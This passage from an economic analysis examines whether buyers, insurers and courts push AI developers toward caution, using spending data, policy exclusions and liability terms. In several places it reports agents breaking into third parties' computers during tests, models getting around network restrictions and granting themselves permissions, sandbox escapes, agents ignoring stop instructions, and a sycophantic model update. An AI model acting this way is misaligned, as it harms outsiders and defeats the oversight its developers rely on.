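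Payment records also suggest that coding matters most. Ramp handles company cards and bills for tens of thousands of US businesses. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. In 2025, two coding products, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, according to VentureBeat figures repeated in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

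Coding ability and reliability overlap, since a model that writes correct code more often is a more reliable programmer. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's sales how much buyers value each. A buyer choosing a more reliable model over a more capable one would be clearer evidence. Salesforce's customers come closest, but they were asking for security, which only partly overlaps with reliability.

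Programmers may also be the customers who need reliability least. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person usually reviews what a coding assistant writes before it takes effect, and they think this is why such assistants have become popular despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

Anthropic has gained business customers quickly. In April 2026, 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). But the measure counts a business with one subscription the same as one that spends millions, and Ramp's customers are mostly American, as The Decoder notes. It is still more independent than a survey that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third,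 because the investment firm that ran the survey, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI also disputes Menlo's numbers.

OpenAI has not lost many customers in the process. Its share was 40.6% in October 2026, the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's rose from 16.6% to 44.8%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). (Ramp changed its method after April, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) Many businesses evidently added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. In early 2026, 16% paid both, double the share a year earlier. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, suggests that different teams may prefer different models, or that businesses may be trying a second supplier before picking one. OpenAI would have lost more customers if businesses were leaving it over its reliability.

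Price also limits demand for quality. In late 2025, Kahn thought most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. The following summer, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* describes as the best-performing model on the market. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. A developer that spent heavily on making a model more dependable might also struggle to charge for the improvement.

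Large companies are using more agents even though the agents are unreliable. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. It recorded what employees believed about their companies before that summer's incidents.

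Companies do abandon some agents. The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that they would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or inadequate control of risks. Only the last of these causes has much to do with controllability. A cancelled project would hurt a developer only if the customer spent less overall, and a company that gives up on a customer-service agent may well keep buying coding tools.

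### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders believe that a careful company can use competition to make the whole industry safer. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Anthropic can start such a "race to the top" because rivals will want to copy a careful developer's precautions if it also sells a leading model. Fortune (2025) reports that he contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as possible without minding the risks. His main example of the race to the top is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and hoped that others would follow.

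His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the commercial version of the argument in a talk at Stanford in 2026. She said that businesses dislike risk and do not want AI that makes things up or behaves unpredictably, so it is "actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell 2026). Dario Amodei also told Kahn that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. A company that earns money from people's attention has a reason to make its products addictive. OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 partly supports him, since ordinary users liked a model that flattered them.

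The argument is most convincing for faults that a customer suffers directly. A bank whose AI agent invents account balances will complain or leave, and the developer will want to fix the fault before its rivals do. But the bank would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe. An extra precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million is worth $1 million to the world, but a customer that would bear one hundred-thousandth of the loss should pay only $10 for it.

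The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop wastes its owner's money, and it might also be harder to contain if it were much more capable. Customers who pay for agents that stop when told to may therefore help to prevent a disaster, even though none of them would pay for that purpose. This depends on how far the faults that annoy customers today share causes with the ones that could lead to a catastrophe. Customers would never notice some dangerous abilities, such as the ability to explain how to make a biological weapon, because they don't affect ordinary work.

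Imitation can also be slow or incomplete. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, but Meta did not publish a comparable framework until February 2025. A single developer that never imitates the others could still do great damage.

The claim that safety sells is partly about reputation. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe impressed engineers, business buyers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence. She suspects that these groups would have trusted the company anyway. A good reputation helps buyers who can't judge a model for themselves, much as brand names do in Akerlof's account. But it rewards a developer for seeming careful, and buyers would struggle to tell if the developer stopped its extra testing.

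At Stanford, Daniela Amodei also described a limit to her argument. She said that safety and business had been completely aligned "until pretty recently", but that models are now improving so fast that the two conflict over timing. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from general release because it feared they could help people carry out cyberattacks and needed more time to understand the risks. She said that customers would all have loved to use the models, and that telling them to wait was uncomfortable.

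Anthropic showed restraint by delaying a release, but customers wanted the opposite. Daniela Amodei said that the company returned to its mission when it made the decision. The risk fell largely on potential victims of computer attacks, while customers would have gained a more capable model immediately. An executive may exaggerate how eager customers are for her product, but her account is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers were holding the company back.

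### How buyers cope with unreliable agents

A business that doesn't trust an agent can still buy it and take precautions, such as having an employee check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking the agent's version takes 10. If the agent fails 10% of the time and the employee redoes the failed tasks, each task takes an average of 16 minutes of human work. If the agent fails only 1% of the time, the average falls to 10.6 minutes. A tenfold drop in failures therefore saves only 5.4 minutes per task for a buyer who keeps checking. The buyer saves another 10 minutes if the agent becomes dependable enough that nobody has to check its work.

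Most businesses do not seem to let AI agents work on their own yet. Kharazian and his colleague Ryan Stevens looked for signs of such agents by comparing AI use on different days of the week. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, Freedom Bunker reports. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Distrust of agents may be one reason for the low Sunday use, but there may be others, such as agents that answer customers or repair software having less to do that day.

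A buyer can also give an agent narrow permissions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial into real use. Narrow permissions can also protect outsiders, because an agent without internet access can't easily attack other people's computers. But the buyer has to choose these limits, and it will mainly be thinking of its own losses.

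Many businesses also use several suppliers. The heaviest spenders mix leading models with cheaper ones and are not tied to one company, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). They can move work to another model when one fails or gets worse. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools as minimal. Customers also have the stronger position in contract negotiations, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

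Easy switching lets buyers punish an unreliable developer, and it also shortens a first mover's advantage. A developer that releases three months late can win its customers back if its model is better, but it loses their spending in the meantime because they can send their work to a rival the same day. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how badly the developer needs the money that quarter.

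These precautions mostly slow the adoption of agents inside the buyer's company. The developer still releases its model on schedule, and a customer that limits what the agent can do may keep paying for it. Precautions can even encourage an early release, as cheap patches can, because a flawed release costs the developer less when customers catch some of the errors. Those customers may do little to protect people outside the business, so precautions that make sense for each buyer could leave third parties worse off.

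Human review seems to make a mediocre agent good enough to sell, much like the extra safety training that businesses add in Tsoy's model.

### Did customers leave after the incidents of summer 2026?

The summer of 2026 provided a rough test of whether buyers punish a developer for losing control of its agents. In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The victims were third parties, and the agents had not failed at customers' work. Ramp's figures show no rush by customers to leave either company.

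| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI's share seems to have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points in August, judging by the monthly change that Ramp reported for September. It then rose by 1.12 points in September, more than Anthropic's did. The August dip could be noise. If it instead reflects a few cautious companies leaving, others soon replaced them.

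Spending growth slowed more noticeably than customer growth. Ramp recorded almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September, and spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13% in September, according to Freedom Bunker. Businesses bought more tokens over the same period, which they would probably not have done if the incidents had made them lose trust in the models. Kharazian thinks falling prices were the main cause of the slowdown, and the average price per million tokens fell by another 21% in the month before his November update.

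The payment data could still miss some losses. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so one large customer could leave without changing the share of businesses that pay. A hospital or bank that postponed its first purchase would not appear as a loss. OpenAI's share might also have grown faster without the incidents. Perhaps some buyers privately demanded new safeguards and then stayed. No major customer appears to have said publicly that it left or delayed a purchase because of the incidents, but companies rarely explain such decisions.

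Buyers may not have reacted because they care mainly about their own work. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a developer's test does not harm the average customer. A careful buyer might treat the incident as a warning about what the same agent could do inside the buyer's own network. It seems from the figures that few did, or that those who did tightened permissions and kept paying.

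### When demand for reliability speeds development

Buyers often want a reliable agent to finish longer tasks without help, which requires much higher reliability at each step. If a task has 50 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. A developer can approach that level by building a more capable model that plans better and notices its own errors. So a customer that asks for a more reliable agent may in effect be asking the developer to release its next model sooner.

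Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of better models brought little improvement in consistency, which gives some reason to doubt that greater capability will be enough to make agents reliable. This could favour restraint, because if agents remain too unreliable to work alone, businesses may spend less than developers expect, leaving developers less money to train new models. Flat spending in late summer hints at how this could happen, although the cause seems to have been prices rather than reliability.

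A shortage of revenue might also make a developer hurry. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, after the share of businesses that pay it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026. In October, customer-service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify, up from 0.8% in June. These teams may use agents that answer customers directly, where reliability is very important, but Kharazian thinks they are likely to choose cheaper and faster models over the most capable ones. A developer that spent months making its agent more reliable could then lose them to a cheaper rival. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also found that businesses remain sensitive to the cost of the leading models.

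For now, the demand for dependable coding agents brings in a great deal of money that developers can spend on computing power and research. It also leads them to improve a tool they use themselves. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told Kahn that the company makes specialised products only if they help solve a difficult problem in general intelligence or create a "flywheel effect" that speeds progress towards superhuman AI. He said the coding agent Claude Code met the second condition because AI models could write the code for future models. By late 2025, Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's code, which programmers then checked and edited.

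A more reliable coding agent saves customers time checking its work, and it can save the developer's own researchers as much. Rabanser and colleagues, who want developers to take reliability more seriously, expect measuring it to speed up the development of new models, because researchers need to know where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones.

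## Can insurers make developers slow down?

Insurers don't yet have enough at stake in frontier AI to slow its developers. The specialist AI policies on sale pay out at most about $50 million, and the premium for one would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. In principle, though, an insurer could supply some of the caution that business buyers lack. Its business is pricing rare losses, and covering harm to third parties gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm.

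### How insurance could restrain a developer

Suppose a developer wants cover for damage that its new agent might do to other people's computers. The insurer tests the agent, estimates how often it will cause losses and how large they will be, and sets a premium to match. The insurer can offer a discount if the developer tests for another three months, refuse to pay if the developer has switched off its monitoring, or decline to insure the agent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers sometimes fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

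Insurers have had this kind of power in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt its model codes as law, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying liability insurance to tankers carrying its oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers had few places to unload.

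The tankers' owners gave in because they couldn't trade without insurance. AI developers are in a slightly similar position. Trout writes that they practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses. An insurer could therefore cost a developer far more by refusing to renew those policies than by raising the premium.

But insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier release game, a company tests its model first if a flawed release would cost it more than 80. Suppose the cost is 100, and an insurer agrees to pay half for a fixed premium. The company now loses only 50 from a flawed release, so it releases early.

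If the insurer can see whether the company tested, it can charge an extra 10 for an untested model, which is the 20% chance of a flaw times the 50 the insurer would have to pay. The company then goes back to testing. Accurate pricing only restores the caution the company had without insurance. To make the company more careful than that, the insurer must do more, such as find dangers the company overlooked or make it pay for risks it would otherwise have ignored.

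Trout argues that insurers can make developers slow down, mainly where the risk is a catastrophe that harms outsiders. Insurers have less to add when a product harms its own customers, because those customers already punish the company. He also expects founders to be overconfident and competition to push them to spend too little on safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the paper.

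### What an insurer needs

An insurer can price a common error by testing how often it happens. If an agent handles a million refunds a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong at a cost of $200, the insurer should expect to pay $200,000. It can't use this method to price a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a developer has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Full cover should cost $100 million a year in the first case and $10 million in the second. Five years without a disaster at ten developers would be only weak evidence for the lower risk, because there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none even at the higher risk.

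The losses so far don't give insurers a typical figure. CSIS cites a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic and a ruling that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. It judged that generative AI failed three and struggled with five.

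Insurers also know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI, and even less about models that developers have kept from general release. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that limited access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", as quoted by CSIS. So a developer that shows restraint by restricting a dangerous model can also make that model harder for outsiders to assess.

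Failures must also be fairly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. The insurer should expect ten claims, worth $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost never face more than 20. But if all the businesses use the same model and only ever fail together, there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion that year. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

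According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But he said they can't afford a mistake by one developer that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

A fault in one of the most popular models could cause losses for many insured businesses at once, so insurers have a strong interest in the safety of those models. But they mostly insure the businesses that use the models rather than the developers. An insurer could charge a business less for using a model that had passed an independent audit. Developers might then compete to pass, but only if the discount were large enough to change which model businesses chose.

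### AI exclusions

Some insurers have responded to these difficulties by preparing to remove AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes injuries, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from general liability cover if they arise from generative AI.
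- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes injuries and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. This definition plainly includes the models that frontier developers sell.

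The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover the personal liability of directors and officers, professional mistakes, or the managers of benefit plans. Because an allegation is enough, a claimant who merely mentions AI could give the insurer grounds to refuse payment.

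In 2026, more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, CSIS reports, and regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports 2,369 filings of such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but one insurer may file several forms in dozens of states.

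Far fewer insurers seem to be using the exclusions, although nobody has published a count. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Bloomberg Law describes their rollout as limited. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to implement its exclusion, and a spokesman later said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. So some filings are weak evidence of what an insurer intends. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but he had a commercial interest in their adoption because he was about to sell replacement cover.

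Competition is one reason for insurers to hesitate to exclude AI from their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to switch away from any insurer that imposed AI exclusions, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Insurers that need customers may therefore keep covering AI without yet knowing how to price it.

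Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk currently falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Trout reports that brokers generally expect this "silent" cover to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far. This arrangement does little to encourage restraint, because general liability insurers do not price AI risk, according to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re (quoted by CSIS). A careless company therefore pays the same premium as a careful one and still passes part of its losses to its insurer.

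Exclusions would end that subsidy and make companies bear more of their own losses. A business that lost its cover might delay using agents or insist on better ones. CSIS fears that exclusions could severely slow AI adoption, and in the worst case halt it. That seems unlikely while most exclusions remain unused and large companies keep expanding their use of agents. Even if adoption slowed, a developer would lose only sales. OpenAI's standard contract, for example, caps what the company owes a business customer at the previous 12 months' fees.

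### Insurance written for AI

Other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI, mostly to businesses that use it. Testudo covers companies that build a supplier's model into, for instance, a customer-service chatbot. It pays for claims over wrong answers, defamation, copyright infringement, leaked data, injuries and property damage. According to Big “I”, Testudo said when it announced the product that it would not yet insure developers, which it thought existing technology policies covered, and it promised customers no invasive or time-consuming audits. Without such audits, the insurer would learn little about whether the model is safe.

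Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy comes unusually close to insuring controllability. According to National Law Review, it can pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. It can also pay for misdirected transactions and for the bill when an out-of-control agent keeps using paid AI services. Insurers could eventually learn from these claims which agents ignore limits most often, something buyers struggle to find out from a short trial.

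Policies that require testing have a better chance of influencing AI developers. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold such cover since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system performs worse. It evaluated and then insured an AI tool for screening mortgages. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that its policies cover up to $50 million.

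AIUC, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, also offers up to $50 million in coverage. It publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with requirements for areas such as security, data protection and reliability. Auditors check a company's controls against the standard, and testers try to make the agent fail. ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices, is a customer. If a company like that needed the certificate to reassure a large client, a failed audit might lead it to postpone a launch, but it could just as easily fix the problem quickly.

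Frontier developers have ordinary corporate insurance, but little of it covers the new risks of AI. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for these risks. Lewin-Smith, quoted in Hindustan Times, says the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

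### Why the premium is too small to matter

A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. At an assumed premium of 5% of the limit, it would cost $2.5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $2.5 million every 20 minutes.

If the insurer doubled the premium unless Anthropic tested its next model for another three months, releasing on schedule would cost an extra $2.5 million. Losing only 1% of a quarter's revenue to the delay would cost Anthropic $168 million. At the same rate, the extra premium would match that loss only if the insurer provided nearly $3.4 billion of cover.

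Some industries do buy that much cover. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout estimates that a single company can combine several to reach about $20 billion at most. At an annual premium of 5%, $20 billion of cover would cost $1 billion a year, so a 20% discount for extra testing would save $200 million. That could plausibly persuade a developer to delay a release. Insurers would first have to offer frontier developers tens of times as much cover as OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

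A developer can also do without insurance if it has enough money. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could pay a $10 billion claim itself, though it has committed to pay suppliers of computing power much more than it holds. A company that pays its own claims avoids the moral hazard that insurance creates, but no outsider checks its judgment of the risks.

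A developer could also set up a captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive can buy further cover from reinsurers, who may scrutinize the developer. Without reinsurers, the developer sets its own conditions, and the captive is unlikely to refuse a release that its owner wants.

Small policies can still have some influence. The Wall Street Journal reported that insurers sell them to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. The tests behind such a policy amount to an informal audit, and if they found something alarming, a developer might delay a model to fix it, regardless of the premium. No insurer appears to have announced such a delay.

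Executives may also worry more about their own money than about the company's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse to cover directors and officers for a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That could make executives less willing to ignore warnings, but also less willing to have them put in writing. Trout notes that critics have caught insurers in other industries encouraging customers to hide information.

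### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its existing insurance may not cover harm from misuse of its models, from the models' own behaviour or from their use in high-risk settings. The company may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic also warns that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

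To make developers slow down, an insurer needs expertise as much as money. An insurer that didn't understand frontier models could pay victims if it had enough money, but it couldn't tell Anthropic which safeguards to add. Anthropic's staff probably know more about the risks than any insurer does.

Other parts of the prospectus help explain insurers' reluctance. Anthropic discloses that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they didn't have, and concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", as quoted by Bloomberg Law. Some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Others cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox is clearly acting outside that purpose.

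Anthropic may be overstating the shortage of insurance to protect itself from lawsuits, but brokers and AI insurers also describe one. Anthropic has kept selling its models during the shortage, whereas tankers that lacked insurance in 2012 couldn't dock.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Many insurers expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. At first, ordinary policies covered some losses from hacking because nobody had thought to exclude them. Over about 20 years, insurers added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. The new policies spread widely only after large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers better records of losses.

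Cyber insurance succeeded as a business, but its effect on security was disappointing. In a 2025 study of its lessons for AI, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and coverage instead of making customers more secure. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. By reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably also helped finance the attackers.

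CSIS, which reports these findings, also claims that insurers' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both could be true, since an insurer may get thousands of companies to complete the same checklist without making them much harder to hack. CSIS blames the failure on insurers' lack of tools, saying they couldn't see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their data properly. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents.

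Insurers would still compete for customers if they had better data. A cyber insurer that demanded expensive precautions could lose a customer to one that didn't, much as a developer that tests for longer can lose sales to a faster rival. Marsh's threat to move clients away from insurers with AI exclusions suggests that AI insurers will face the same pressure.

Insurers have mostly responded to the rogue agents of summer 2026 by reviewing their policy wording. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were considering whether an AI agent fits their policies' definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Verisk was drafting exclusions for agents before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. These changes determine who pays after an accident but don't directly require developers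 to test for longer. The whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, so a single $10 billion loss would equal about two-thirds of that.

### Private regulators and a government backstop

Trout thinks insurers may be better suited to catastrophes than to ordinary hacking, because no insurer could cover a catastrophe alone. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as the model. Insurers that pool their money no longer compete for the same customer, so none can win business by relaxing the rules. They also share the benefits of safety research, which a single insurer would hesitate to fund if its rivals benefited too. Because they have few past disasters to count, they have to study how one might happen.

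This answers the objection about competition better than the one about capacity. A pool that could pay $20 billion would still leave most of a $1 trillion disaster uninsured, and insurance could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Trout replies that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the chance of worse ones. That is reasonable where both kinds of disaster have the same cause, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox.

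He doesn't expect such a pool to form by itself. He proposes that governments require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Governments would also forbid them to rely on captives (insurers owned by a single developer). Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to want strict rules for everyone. But the developers would own the insurer that judges them, and if all of them were in a hurry, they might agree on lenient rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on nuclear power.

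CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop that would pay for catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The United States created one for nuclear accidents in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. CSIS admits that the nuclear scheme fits AI poorly. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of processes.

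A government backstop would compensate victims who might otherwise get nothing, but it could also encourage racing, because developers have less reason to prevent the worst losses if taxpayers cover them for free. Trout suggests that the government charge developers for this protection according to the risk they create. The charge would work like a tax on dangerous releases, but only if officials could estimate the danger better than insurers can.

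CSIS mainly wants insurance to make businesses confident enough to adopt AI faster, rather than to slow AI down. It warns that China is already using policy on insurance to speed up adoption. In March 2026, Chinese ministries named AI a priority for specialised cover. Good insurance could make AI agents safer and still increase sales, which would give developers more money for the next model.

An insurer that required three months of testing before every major release would slow the release race. But developers can currently release without insurance, so they don't have to accept that condition. They would have to if insurance were mandatory, as Trout proposes, though the insurer's power to delay releases would then come from the law.

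## Do courts and regulators make developers pay for failures?

Developers have so far paid for little of the harm that faulty models cause. Their contracts leave most business losses with the buyer, the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots have been settled or are still in progress, and the AI laws now in force mostly require developers to publish information. The largest known payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, was for copying books, not for harm caused by a faulty model.

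### What the contracts leave to the buyer

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business gets the models "as is", with no promise that their answers are accurate or complete. The business must judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. If something goes wrong, Anthropic owes nothing for lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. For other losses, it owes at most the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent.

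OpenAI offers slightly more. In its May 2025 services agreement, it promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, and it lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But it accepts no liability for test versions, which customers use at their own risk. The January 2026 version still has the 12-month cap and excludes lost profits, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

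Suppose an online shop pays Anthropic $200,000 a year for an agent that manages its orders. The agent wrecks the ordering system. The shop loses $1.4 million in profits while it is closed and pays contractors $600,000 to rebuild the system. It can't claim the lost profits, and the cap reduces the $600,000 to $200,000. Anthropic therefore pays at most 10% of the $2 million loss. The shop might get nothing, because it would have to persuade an arbitrator that Anthropic broke a contract that promises very little.

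American tort law usually doesn't help such a buyer either. If a product harms only the buyer's finances, courts generally limit the buyer to claims under its contract.

The main exception concerns intellectual property. Both developers will defend a paying customer against a claim that the model's output infringes a copyright, and the cap doesn't apply. The other big suppliers had made similar promises by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. So developers will take on a risk that worries their customers, at least when the rest of the industry does the same. Their standard terms include no comparable protection for a customer whose database is deleted by an agent.

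OpenAI also requires businesses that build products on its models to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over those products. If a shop's chatbot gives a visitor dangerous advice and the visitor sues both companies, the shop may have to pay OpenAI's legal bill and damages as well as its own.

These terms are fairly reasonable for the price. A developer may charge a few cents for an answer without knowing whether the customer will use it to cook a meal or to plan a merger, and the customer is better placed to check the answer. Large customers can also negotiate better terms. But a developer that expects to pay for a tenth of its customers' losses has much less reason to prevent them than one that expects to pay for all of them.

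Even with the liability caps, if one flaw harmed every customer, Anthropic might owe each of them a year's fees, which would total a year's revenue from those customers. But its standard terms rule out class actions, so each customer would have to bring its own claim.

### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

People who never signed a business contract can sue under the ordinary law on accidents. They usually claim negligence, product liability or both.

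A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a company should take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by five percentage points. The testing would save $50 million on average, so by Hand's test a developer that skips it fails to take reasonable care.

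Hand's formula includes harm to outsiders as well as to customers. If every victim sued and courts accurately measured the cost of testing and the expected harm, negligence law would give developers a financial reason to do all the testing that was worth its cost to society. In practice, a victim has to discover what testing the developer skipped and prove that it would have prevented the harm.

Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence, because a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The victim still has to show that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the harm. Courts must also decide whether a chatbot is a product, since companies can argue that they provide a service or that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

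Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She did not decide whether the design was defective.

No jury decided Garcia's case, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google had paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in a licensing deal and rehired its founders, but said it had no role in designing the company's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Because the terms are secret, other developers can't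 tell how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

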